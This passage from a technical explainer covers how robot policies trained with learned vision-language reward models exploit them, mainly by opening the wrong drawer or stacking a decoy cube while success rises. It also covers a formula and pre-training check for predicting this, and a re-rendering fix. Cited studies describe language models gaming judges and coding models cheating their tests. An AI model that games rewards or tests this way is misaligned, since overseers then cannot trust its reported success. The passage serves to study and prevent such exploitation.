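| As above, but the finished state scores only 0.80 | 80 × 0.85 = 68 | 5 × 0.85 + 75 × 0.80 = 64.25 |
| Change in progress at every step | 0 | 0.15 |
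| Progress once, at the end | 0.85 | 1 |

If success ends the rollout, the policy stops collecting reward once it finishes the task, so it can earn more by delaying. Discounting doesn't change this much. Holding the can forever at a score of h gives a discounted return of h + γh + γ²h + … = h/(1 − γ), while finishing at once gives 1. Holding therefore gives a higher return whenever h is greater than 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a score above 0.01 is enough. At γ = 0.9, the value Schroeder and colleagues used on their physical robot, holding the can at a score of 0.85 would still give a return of 8.5.

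Letting every rollout run to full length fixes the problem only if the model scores the finished state higher than the state where the robot still holds the can. It may well score the finished state lower, because the arm moves away after the release and the image may then look less like a robot working on the task. In Assemble-Nut, an extreme case, the VLM accepted finished clips far less often than unfinished ones.

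*TimeRewarder* (2025) rewards the change in estimated distance to completion, so a policy that stands still gets almost no reward. This removes the reward for hovering, but it can't make a policy let go of the can if the model already scores the held can as finished. Schroeder and colleagues tried this type of reward for SOLE-R1 and found that using the progress value itself as the reward at each step was sufficient. SOLE-R1 is harder to exploit than most reward models, so their finding may not apply to models that are easier to exploit.

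A success detector can also end the rollout. Suppose it checks every step, and the first "yes" stops the rollout and gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a false "yes" at step 20, with the can still in the gripper, is worth 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, while a correct "yes" at step 26 is worth 0.99²⁶ ≈ 0.77. The policy therefore gets more reward by triggering the detector early. The rollout also stops before the gripper opens, so the policy gets no chance to practise the release.

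Frequent checks make an early stop likely even without exploitation. If a detector wrongly accepts 5.3% of unfinished steps, as in the nut clips, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false "yes" in 50 such steps is 1 − 0.947⁵⁰, or about 93%. In practice the chance is lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and errors cluster. But clustered errors are also easier for a policy to find and return to.

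A stricter threshold helps somewhat. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned VLM judged rollouts successful too often when it answered yes or no directly, and that accepting a rollout only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8 substantially reduced false positives. Requiring several positive verdicts in a row would filter out brief errors, but a policy that holds still in an accepted pose would still pass.

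Giving the reward only once, at the end, as Lee and colleagues did on their robot, stops the policy from accumulating reward by hovering along the way. But the reward still depends on how the last frame is scored. If the frame gets a 5 whether the gripper is holding the toy monkey above the towel or has put it down, the policy gains nothing by letting go. If the toy sometimes falls off, letting go lowers the expected reward. With a 20% chance of a fall that earns a 1, letting go earns 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 on average, while holding on earns 5.

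Gumbsch and colleagues also gave the reward only at the end of each rollout in their main experiments, and they ran every rollout to its full length. If the simulator had stopped a rollout at true success, the early stop would have signaled to the learning algorithm that the task was done. They queried the VLM at every step only in the nut experiment, to make the effect of false positives easier to see. With end-of-rollout rewards, policies trained with the same kind of detector solved some of the MetaWorld tasks, though far less often than policies trained with ground-truth rewards.

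## How can wrong-object failures grow while task success rises?

In a *wrong-object failure*, the robot performs the requested action on an object that the instruction didn't name, and leaves the requested task undone. For example, it opens the wrong drawer or picks up the wrong dish. This can happen even when the camera has a full view of the scene and the robot completes the movement.

### Top grades for the wrong object

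Liang and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared their model, Robometer, with RoboReward on a physical robot. A Franka arm had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The arm ran π₀, a general-purpose robot policy that succeeded in 20% of trials. π₀ turns random noise into movements. They left it unchanged and trained a second policy to choose the noise.

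At each step, the policy received −1 plus the reward model's score, which lay between 0 and 1. The rollout ended early if the reward model's output counted as success, which required a success probability above 0.6 from Robometer or the top grade, 5 out of 5, from RoboReward. At that step, the −1 became 0. Otherwise the rollout ran for 240 steps.

Under these rules, a false positive lets the policy avoid a lot of negative reward by ending the rollout early. Suppose the model's score is 0.5 at every ordinary step. Without discounting, a rollout that runs to the end earns 240 × −0.5 = −120. If the robot picks up a cup at step 60 and the model mistakenly gives it the top grade, the rollout earns 59 × −0.5 + 1 = −28.5.

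Training ran for 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes on the robot:

| | Robometer | RoboReward-4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positives during training | 18 | 6 |
| False positives during training | 0 | 45 |
| Success after training (20 trials) | 85% | 55% |

RoboReward's success verdicts were wrong in 45 of 51 cases. Liang and colleagues report that it often gave the top grade when the robot handled an object other than the bowl, and that these grades ended rollouts early and reinforced the error. RoboReward was trained to grade finished rollouts, so using it to decide when to stop may have made the problem worse.

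A second task had two stages, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on. π₀ tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave this a score of 5, which let the policy move on to the lid. After training with RoboReward, the policy often dropped the corn into various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate was still 20%, compared with 70% after training with Robometer.

On the bowl task, though, success with RoboReward rose from 20% to 55% despite the false positives. The experiment can't show whether the robot also picked up the wrong object more often, because Liang and colleagues didn't report how often it did so before and after training, and they had no control run with a ground-truth reward. The comparison of final success rates is also weaker than it looks, with 17 successes against RoboReward's 11 in 20 trials each (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.08). The false-positive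 counts are much clearer evidence against RoboReward.

### Two drawers, one instruction

Luo and colleagues supplied the missing measurements and found the same kind of error in Robometer. In their simulated task, a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. A rollout counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. All remaining failures count as "other failures".

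The starting policy was a *diffusion policy*, which generates a short sequence of movements by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. It had learned from demonstrations, without reinforcement learning or a learned reward. In 512 test rollouts, it succeeded 88 times (17.2%), opened the wrong drawer 72 times (14.1%) and failed in some other way 352 times.

Training then took 40 iterations of 126 rollouts each, 5,040 in total. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusted all 251.7 million parameters of the denoising network. Robometer received the instruction and eight frames from a camera that the policy didn't use, and its success probability at the last frame was the only reward.

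The control runs replaced this number with the simulator's measure of completion. This is the final opening of the middle drawer divided by 54 mm, capped at 1, so it neither rewards nor penalises opening the upper drawer. Luo and colleagues tested the starting policy and every trained policy on the same 512 random seeds, so all faced the same test conditions.

They repeated the experiment with three other set-ups. The first used RoboReward-8B as the reward, and the second used Robometer's published recipe, which is the rule from the bowl task with a penalty per step and an early stop. The third began from a *warm start*, a policy on a different drawer layout already trained with both RoboReward and Robometer. The table gives the change in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

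| Starting policy and reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures | All rollouts that opened the upper drawer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations only: Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 | +15.7 ± 3.8 |
| Demonstrations only: RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 | +14.7 ± 4.0 |
| Demonstrations only: Robometer's recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 | +15.0 ± 4.0 |
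| Demonstrations only: true completion | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 | +5.0 ± 4.6 |
| Warm start: Robometer | 5 | +8.4 ± 3.6 | +3.8 ± 3.0 | +6.6 ± 3.4 |
| Warm start: true completion | 3 | +13.3 ± 3.7 | −1.6 ± 2.9 | +0.3 ± 3.3 |

From the first starting policy, Robometer raised wrong-object failures by 9.2 ± 3.8 points more than the control did. The five Robometer runs raised these failures by 9.2 to 13.5 points, while the five control runs changed them by −0.4 to +4.1, so the two groups don't overlap. Only two of the 252 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five separate them this completely, which gives p = 2/252 ≈ .008. Three more runs with each reward, trained on a second machine, didn't overlap either. Over all eight runs per reward, the difference is 8.3 ± 3.3 points.

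The success rate also includes rollouts in which the robot opens both drawers. Over the eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10 points, but about half of that increase came from rollouts in which the robot also pulled out the upper drawer. Successes without this error rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 in the control runs.

Robometer's recipe adds a second problem, because its success test is more likely to fire when the policy opens the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues checked the test on 4,464 drawer rollouts from a related set of experiments. It fired on 89% of the wrong-object failures and only 73% of the successes. It also fired earlier on those failures, on average at step 236 of 300, compared with step 295 for successes. Opening the wrong drawer therefore often spares the policy about 60 steps of the per-step penalty.

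In the warm-start runs, training mostly replaced attempts that had achieved little, turning some into successes and others into wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues compared the rollout for each test seed before and after training, which gave 2,560 pairs over five runs. In 302 pairs, an "other failure" became a success, and in 189 it became a wrong-object failure. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

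Robometer produced roughly 8 to 11 points more wrong-object failures than the control at every threshold from 5 to 50 mm, so the choice of 20 mm doesn't explain the effect. Policies trained with either reward also ended up about equally far from the starting policy, measured by how much their movement distributions differed, so the effect isn't explained by Robometer changing the policy more.

### The same policies on a real arm

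Luo and colleagues then ran the simulator-trained policies on a Franka Research 3 arm, in front of a cabinet built to match the simulated one. They tested the starting policy, three Robometer policies and three control policies, with no further training. Each of the 120 rounds included one trial each of the starting policy, a Robometer policy and a control policy, in random order. Success now required an opening of 6 cm, and a wrong-object failure required an extra 2 cm on the upper drawer.

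| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures | Wrong-object failures in each batch of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 13 of 120 (10.8%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 3, 4, 3 |
| Trained on Robometer | 21 of 120 (17.5%) | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 9, 11, 9 |
| Trained on true completion | 24 of 120 (20.0%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 3, 5, 4 |

Wrong-object failures were 14.2 points more common among the Robometer policies than among the control policies, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0. The researchers had chosen this comparison before the first trial. The interval is wide, so the size of the effect on hardware is uncertain, but all three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any control policy did.

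The rise in success is less certain in the hardware trials. Robometer policies succeeded 6.7 ± 9.2 points more often than the starting policy, an interval that includes zero. The trials therefore confirm that the robot opens the wrong drawer more often, but they can't confirm on their own that it also succeeds more often.

An earlier hardware test used the warm start, with one training run per reward and 40 trials per policy. Wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5% after Robometer training and fell to 17.5% after control training. The differences are in the same direction, but with so few trials, they could be due to chance.

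### How a reward model can score .85 and miss the problem

Before training, a careful engineer would check whether the reward model can tell successes from failures. A common measure is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing.

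On the 512 rollouts of the drawer policy trained only on demonstrations, Robometer's AUROC is .850, which looks good. But the figure averages over two very different kinds of failure. Write S for successes, W for wrong-object failures and N for other failures, and let A(S, W) be the AUROC when the only failures are wrong-object failures. Then

A(S, all failures) = λ · A(S, W) + (1 − λ) · A(S, N)

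where λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. The equation is exact, because the AUROC is an average over pairs of one success and one failure, and every pair contains a failure of one kind or the other.

Here there are 88 successes and 424 failures, which make 37,312 pairs. Only 72 of the failures are wrong-object failures, so λ = 72/424 ≈ .17. Luo and colleagues report A(S, W) = .539 and A(S, N) = .914, which gives

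.17 × .539 + .83 × .914 ≈ .85

Robometer easily distinguishes an opened middle drawer from an attempt that achieves little, but it is barely better than chance at distinguishing an opened middle drawer from an opened upper one. The first comparison accounts for 83% of the pairs, so it largely determines the overall result.

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, making A(S, W) 0, the overall AUROC would still have been .83 × .914 ≈ .76. Something close to this happened in the warm-start study. Over 20,992 rollouts from before, during and after training, the overall AUROC was .813, but the AUROC against wrong-object failures was .372. Robometer usually scored the wrong drawer above the right one, and 13 of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts were wrong-object failures.

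The check also becomes outdated as the policy changes. Training on Robometer raises the share of failures that involve the wrong object from a sixth to about a third. If the two partial scores stayed the same, the overall AUROC would fall from .85 to about .79. Measuring it only on the starting policy would miss this decline.

### Why the policy learns both

Success and wrong-object failures rise together because Robometer scores them almost equally, and both well above other failures. On the same 512 rollouts, it gave successes an average score of .64 and wrong-object failures .61. The average over all rollouts was .32, which implies an average of about .18 for the other failures.

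If training turns 20 of these other failures into successes, the total reward rises by 20 × (.64 − .18) = 9.2. If it turns 10 into successes and 10 into wrong-object failures, the total rises by 10 × .46 + 10 × .43 = 8.9. The policy gains almost as much in the second case, so the reward hardly discourages it from opening the wrong drawer. RoboReward-8B gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, .95. Under the true completion reward, opening only the upper drawer earns nothing.

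Luo and colleagues turn this reasoning into a formula that predicts, from the starting policy's rollouts alone, which failures will become more frequent.

They also tested whether Robometer uses the part of the instruction that says which drawer to open. They took 3,584 recorded rollouts, from the starting policy and six trained ones, and scored the same frames again with different instructions:

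| Instruction given to Robometer | Average score when the robot succeeded in opening the middle drawer | Average score for wrong-object failures (upper drawer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open the middle drawer | .679 | .619 |
| Open the top drawer | .747 | .602 |
| Open the bottom drawer | .761 | .641 |
| Pick up the cup | .012 | .017 |

Every score falls close to zero when the instruction is about a cup, so the model's scores do depend on the type of task. But when the instruction names the top drawer, rollouts that opened the middle drawer score higher than those that opened the top one. The middle-drawer rollouts score highest when the instruction names the bottom drawer. RoboReward-8B made the same error with the top-drawer instruction, giving average grades of 4.91 to the middle-drawer rollouts and 4.83 to the top-drawer ones.

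This may also explain why Robometer had no false positives in the bowl experiment. A bowl looks different from the other things in a kitchen, whereas the drawers of a cabinet differ mainly in position. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both kinds of scene under the same conditions. If it is correct, a reward model's accuracy with one kind of distractor is weak evidence of its accuracy with another.

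### When success falls as well

In another set of drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues left the diffusion policy unchanged and trained only a *selector*, which picks one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy to start from. Wrong-object failures rose in all five Robometer runs. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 of 64 rollouts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Training the selector on the true reward instead produced 54 successes and one wrong-object failure, so the 24 sequences did include good ones.

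A selector can put almost all its weight on the few sequences with the highest scores, and in these runs those sequences led mostly to the wrong drawer. Success clearly fell in three of the five runs. An engineer tracking the success rate would have noticed the problem in those three, but not in the main experiment. A rising success rate can therefore mean that training hasn't yet pushed hard enough for the wrong outcome to displace the right one.

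The effect also depends on the reward model. Luo and colleagues trained six drawer selectors on LIV, an image–text similarity model, and none showed a clear increase in wrong-object failures. Success hardly improved either, so LIV wasn't a useful reward for this task.

### Where else to expect it

The evidence on full policy training comes from two simulated tasks, the drawers and a cube-stacking task, with between one and eight runs per reward. The scenes contain an obvious distractor. In the drawer task, the upper drawer sits next to the middle one, needs the same movement and is already partly open. The starting policy opened it in 14% of rollouts, so training had wrong-object failures to reinforce from the beginning. A policy that never touches the upper drawer gets no reward for opening it, so training would not reinforce that failure, at least at first.

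The researchers chose the first drawer layout by running the starting policy eight times on each of twelve layouts. Among the layouts with two to six successes, they took the one with the most. They didn't select for wrong-object failures, so a lucky choice of layout is less likely, but this procedure doesn't show how common such scenes are in homes or factories.

Tests on recorded videos suggest that the underlying scoring error is widespread but varies between reward models. The survey by Liang and colleagues includes real rollouts in which the robot moves without achieving the required effect or violates part of the instruction, such as which object or destination to use. With VLAC-8B, TOPReward and VLAC-Cut, at least half of these failures scored as high as a typical completed rollout of the same task, but few did with Robometer and GPT-6.1 Sol. The drawer result therefore doesn't mean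 that Robometer ignores the named object in every scene.

The models have more trouble while a rollout is still in progress. General-purpose VLMs often lowered their scores after the robot dropped something, but after a wrong placement they did so barely more often than at any other moment. Even the specialised models that responded most clearly, including Robometer, caught at most half of the wrong placements. Liang and colleagues' explanation is that a dropped object looks like a setback, while a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model compares the destination with the instruction.

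## Can exploitation be predicted and prevented before training starts?

Before any reinforcement learning, the drawer policy opened the wrong drawer in 14% of its rollouts, and Robometer scored those rollouts far above most others. Luo and colleagues show that these two facts are enough to predict that training will make the failure more frequent. An engineer can make this prediction before training starts because it requires only rollouts of the starting policy.

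### Training as reweighting

Suppose training maximises the reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting policy π₀:

E_π[ r ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the score of a whole rollout. KL(π ‖ π₀), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's rollouts. It is 0 when the two policies behave identically and grows as their behaviour diverges. β sets how heavily training penalises departures from π₀, so 1/β measures how strongly training optimises the score.

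The best policy under this objective produces each rollout τ with probability

π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A short proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) rewrites the objective as β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π and the second is never positive, so the maximum is at π = π\*. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read it as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

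Ideal training of this kind keeps the starting policy's rollouts and only changes how often each one occurs. Now group the rollouts by outcome. If outcome c has share p₀(c) before training, its share afterwards is

p(c) = p₀(c) · M_c / M

where M_c is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting rollouts with outcome c, and M is the average over all of them. Under weak optimisation, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, which gives

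p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · [ 1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β ]

So an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its mean reward r̄_c is above the mean r̄ of all rollouts. A failure can therefore become more frequent even if it scores lower than success. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures average .61, compared with .64 for successes and .32 for all rollouts, so the formula predicts that these failures will become more frequent.

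The table shows this calculation for 1/β = 2, using the mean score for each outcome in place of individual rollout scores. The measured shares come from the five main Robometer runs.

| Outcome | Share before | Mean score | exp(2 × score) | Share × weight | Predicted share | Measured share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 3.60 | .62 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | .61 | 3.39 | .48 | 23% | 25% |
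| Other failure | 68.7% | .18 | 1.43 | .98 | 47% | 48% |

The close match is partly luck, since 2 is a convenient value for 1/β. Luo and colleagues didn't apply a fixed penalty for distance in these runs. They kept each update small and stopped after 40 iterations. The calculation also ignores score differences among rollouts with the same outcome. High-scoring successes should become more likely relative to low-scoring ones, which may be why the average score rises by only about .10 in the example but rose by .14 in training. Finally, reweighting can't create new behaviour, and a neural network can't adjust the probability of each rollout separately.

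### Why stronger optimisation can lower success

As 1/β grows, the exponential puts more and more weight on the highest scores. The second drawer policy, the warm start, shows where this can lead. Before training it succeeds in 23% of rollouts and opens the wrong drawer in 17%. Robometer gives its wrong-object failures a mean of .70, its successes .63 and, by subtraction, its other failures about .13. The same simplified calculation then gives these shares:

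| 1/β | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (before training) | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| 3 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 10 | 40% | 59% | 1% |
| 40 | 8% | 92% | 0% |

At first, both successes and wrong-object failures replace low-scoring failures. Once the low-scoring failures run out, wrong-object failures can only increase by replacing successes. The success rate would therefore improve, level off and then collapse.

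The full training runs from the warm start moved only a short way along this path, ending at about 31% success and 20% wrong-object failures. The selectors, which choose among 24 fixed noise sequences, went much further. On average, the five drawer selectors trained on Robometer became as concentrated as a selector that picks evenly among three of the 24 sequences. In these five runs, wrong-object failures came to dominate and success mostly fell.

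Average scores alone can't predict this later stage. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief, and note that a few extreme scores can reverse the direction of the effect under strong optimisation. Suppose every success scores .6, while half of the wrong-object failures score .9 and half score .1, for a mean of .5. At 1/β = 1, training multiplies the frequency of successes by slightly more than that of wrong-object failures. At 1/β = 10, the multiplier for wrong-object failures is about ten times the multiplier for successes.

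A high β would slow the problem but not prevent it, and it would slow learning as well. In the warm-start runs, wrong-object failures and success rose together, by 0.7 and 1.1 percentage points after 10 iterations, 2.0 and 3.1 after 20, 2.7 and 6.2 after 30, and 3.8 and 8.4 after 40. Stopping at any of these points would have left more wrong-object failures than before training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also found no measurable benefit from a penalty in its experiments on language models. At a given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the learned reward but not the "gold" reward that stood in for the true one.

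*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves the more hopeful result that optimisation under such a penalty still improves the true outcome if the reward model's errors are independent of that outcome and rarely extreme. Robometer's errors can't be very extreme because its scores lie between 0 and 1. But they aren't independent of the outcome, because Robometer consistently overrates one kind of failure.

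### A prediction about two cubes

Luo and colleagues explained the main drawer result after seeing it. For a stronger test, they wrote down predictions for a second simulated task before training on it. The robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, and a decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, lies beside the target. Stacking the decoy counts as a wrong-object failure. The starting policy learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, so it could stack either cube.

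This policy chooses a cube mostly by its position. In one scene with the near-red decoy, 74% of its stacks used the cube in the upper position, and when the researchers swapped the cubes the figure was 78%. In a second scene the figures were 17% and 23%. Robometer also responds more to position than to the cube. Its mean scores for the starting policy's stacks were:

| Cube stacked | Taken from the upper position | Taken from the lower position |
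| --- | --- | --- |
| Bright red target | .55 | .73 |
| Near-red decoy | .52 | .67 |

Because the policy picks a position, a decoy stack mainly replaces a target stack, so the relevant comparison is between their scores. With the target in the upper position, the decoy stack scores .67 and the target stack .55, so Luo and colleagues predicted that training would favour the decoy. With the cubes swapped, the decoy stack scores .52 and the target stack .73, so they predicted no increase in decoy stacks.

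Both predictions held. In the first placement, three training runs on Robometer raised the rate of decoy stacks from 20% to 69%, while the same training on the true reward eliminated them. After the swap, training on Robometer reduced decoy stacks from 18% to zero and raised success to 88%. The scenes, cubes and reward model were the same in both placements, so exploitation depended on which cube lay in the position that Robometer scores higher.

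In a third placement, the target stayed in the upper position, but training mixed scenes with the near-red decoy and scenes with the blue one. Applied to each colour separately, the formula predicts that near-red decoy stacks will gain on target stacks, as in the first placement. But the policy chooses positions in much the same way for both colours, and a blue decoy stack from the lower position scores only .17. Averaged over both colours, decoy stacks score about .45 and target stacks .67, so Luo and colleagues predicted that the policy would favour the target with both. As predicted, adding the easy blue decoy to training protected the policy against the difficult near-red one: decoy stacks fell to zero, and overall success reached 84%.

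Choosing the right comparison takes more judgment than any other part of the method. If Luo and colleagues had used the drawer rule and compared decoy stacks with all rollouts, they would have wrongly predicted growth in the second and third placements, because decoy stacks scored about .52 and .45 there, while all rollouts averaged .34 and .30.

The formula also suggests a simpler reason why the comparison with successes works for stacking. Training eliminated most attempts that stacked nothing, and after that only the difference in score between the two kinds of stack matters. In the drawer task, nearly half of the rollouts were still failing in other ways when training stopped. If so, an engineer should make both comparisons. A failure that scores above the average of all rollouts should become more common early in training, and one that also scores above successes should eventually replace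 them.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

The selectors can be used to test whether the formula predicts the size of the change as well as its direction. For a drawer selector, the formula gives the exact best policy if the average score and outcomes of each noise sequence are known. Luo and colleagues estimated these from rollouts that didn't come from the selector being predicted. Their 20 training runs covered both tasks, two reward models and two training algorithms. Counting the near-red and blue decoys separately gives 29 settings, and the formula could be applied to 26 of them. Across those 26, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was .89 for wrong-object failures and .79 for success.

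The researchers chose 1/β for these forecasts after training, so that the predicted rise in reward matched the rise each run had reached. Without this step, one can still rank settings by how far wrong-object failures score above the mean. For the drawer selectors trained on Robometer, this gap correlated at .80 with the measured increase, while the AUROC of successes against wrong-object failures correlated at only .10. With only five such runs, the comparison is suggestive at best.

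Wrong-object failures increased in 11 of the 20 runs, and the effect of each decoy depended on the reward model. The image–text model LIV led all four of its stacking selectors to the blue decoy and none to the near-red one. Robometer led selectors to the near-red decoy in two of the five runs with that decoy, and never to the blue one. A scene that is safe with one reward model can therefore be unsafe with another.

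Forecasts for the full policies are less accurate. Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 starting rollouts one by one, again matching the rise in reward. Starting from the policy trained only on demonstrations, they predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, while the measured increases over all eight Robometer runs were 10.0 and 10.2. From the warm start, the forecast for wrong-object failures was almost exact (3.9 against 3.8), but success rose twice as much as predicted. When the reward was a success classifier trained on simulator labels, success rose half as much as predicted. The formula correctly predicted the direction of every statistically clear change, but its estimates of size are not accurate enough to replace measuring the trained policy.

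### The check before training

Luo and colleagues turn the condition into a check with four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test scenes.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the rollouts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more frequent.

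This took between 120 and 512 rollouts in their studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can supply the labels. With a physical robot, a person can label the rollouts by watching videos, which is feasible for a few hundred rollouts but not for every rollout of every run.

The table shows how the check performed in nine studies. The last column gives the difference in wrong-object failures, in percentage points, between training on the learned reward and training on the true one. An asterisk marks predictions the researchers calculated only after training. "Re-rendered" refers to a repaired version of Robometer's reward.

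| Study | Mean score, wrong object | Mean score, competing rollouts | Predicted rise? | Wrong-object failures | Learned minus true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawer: Robometer | .61 | .32 | yes\* | 14% → 25% | +9.2 ± 3.8 |
| Drawer: RoboReward-8B | .95 | .79 | yes | 14% → 26% | +9.7 ± 3.5 |
| Drawer: Robometer's recipe | .70 | .63 | yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 ± 3.6 |
| Drawer, warm start: Robometer | .70 | .34 | yes\* | 17% → 20% | +5.3 ± 2.8 |
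| Drawer: re-rendered | .19 | .27 | no | 14% → 16% | 0.0 ± 2.9 |
| Stacking, target upper, near-red decoy: Robometer | .67 | .55 | yes | 20% → 69% | +68.8 ± 8.1 |
| Stacking, target lower, near-red decoy: Robometer | .52 | .73 | no | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target upper, both decoys: Robometer | about .45 | .67 | no | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target upper, near-red decoy: re-rendered | .01 | .55 | no | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

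All nine predictions were right, including the seven made in advance, but they aren't nine independent tests because they involve only two tasks and three starting policies. The stacking results are the most convincing because the check gave different answers for scenes that looked almost the same.

The size of the gap in scores is a poor predictor of the size of the effect. Robometer's recipe had a gap of .07 and Robometer itself had a gap of .29, but each led to 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than the true reward. The recipe's rewards cover a much narrower range, and the training algorithm rescales rewards to a standard spread, so a small gap can have as much effect as a large one.

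The check also showed that Robometer scores wrong-object failures above successes on real images. Luo and colleagues had it score videos of the starting policy's 120 trials on the physical arm. The ten wrong-object failures averaged .59, the successes .34 and all trials .10. No one trained a policy on those images, so this shows only that the scoring error carries over from the simulator.

### What the first rollouts leave out

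The formula multiplies the starting share of each behaviour, so it cannot predict anything about a behaviour that is absent from the sample. A failure that occurs in 1% of rollouts has a 30% chance of being absent from a sample of 120, but less than a 1% chance of being absent from 512. A failure that occurs once in a thousand rollouts would be absent from a sample of 512 about 60% of the time, but would occur about five times in the first 5,040, so training could reinforce a failure that the check missed.

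Experiments on language models show that how often a model gives an exploitative answer before training helps predict whether that answer will spread. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with another language model as the judge. They first taught it to give 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a single opening brace, at controlled rates. Then, before training on the problems began, they multiplied how often the model gave each answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the answer with the highest product was the first to spread. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first answer to spread in only 6 of those runs.

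Their results also support the comparison with the mean. With a yes-or-no judge, a worthless answer's mean reward is its acceptance rate, and the mean over all rollouts is the judge's overall acceptance rate. In one run, the answer with the highest product didn't spread; its acceptance rate was 30%, barely above the overall 26%. Exploitation occurred on hard problems, where the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers early in training, but never on easy ones, where they accepted about two thirds.

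A weak starting policy is therefore more likely to learn the wrong behavior, because its many low-scoring failures lower the mean score. Improving the policy doesn't always solve the problem. With the drawer scores (.64 for success, .61 for wrong-object failures and .18 for other failures), wrong-object failures score below the mean only when successes outnumber other failures by more than 14 to one.

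A check on the starting policy can't reliably predict what happens later. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, an answer that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced the first winner, although the new answer's product had been low at the start. Timing is even harder to predict. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained coding models that could cheat their tests. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the point where they cheated in half of their attempts. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem all affected the timing. The *SimHack* simulator predicted the typical onset for new training set-ups with an error of about 11%, but the researchers first had to fit it to ten completed training runs.

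The check's most serious limit for robots is that someone has to name the failure in advance. Suppose 2% of the "other failures" are rollouts where the gripper hovers beside the handle, and the reward model scores these at .8. The average for other failures stays near .18, so the check gives no warning, even though the formula predicts that hovering will become more common. An engineer could look for such cases by watching the highest-scoring failures, but Luo and colleagues tested the check only with categories they had fixed beforehand.

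### Putting the other drawer back

If the check predicts that training will increase an unwanted behaviour, the reward has to change. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that prevents the increase. In the worked drawer example, subtracting about .30 from the score of each wrong-object failure would hold these failures at 14%. But applying the penalty requires a detector that recognises these failures in every training rollout, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

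Luo and colleagues found a repair that needs no such labels when training takes place in a simulator. Robometer overrates wrong-object failures because an object moves in the images. So after each rollout, they take the simulator states behind the eight frames that Robometer would normally receive, and in each state they return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position. The robot and the named objects stay as they are. They then render the eight images again and score them with the unchanged Robometer.

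If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new images show both drawers as they were before the attempt and the arm where it ended up. The mean score for wrong-object failures falls from .61 to .19, close to the mean for other failures, while successes still average .61. In stacking, the mean score for decoy stacks falls from .67 to .01.

The table compares training on this *re-rendered reward* with two simpler alternatives. Ranges cover three runs, and single figures are one run.

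| Reward | Stacking: successes of 128 | Stacking: decoy stacks | Drawer: successes of 512 | Drawer: wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 24 | 26 | 88 | 72 |
| Unnamed objects put back | 102–106 | 0 | 159–162 | 72–92 |
| Images rendered again, nothing put back | 1–29 | 47–91 | 145 | 133 |
| No reward if an unnamed object moved over 1 mm | not reported | not reported | 25 | 29 |

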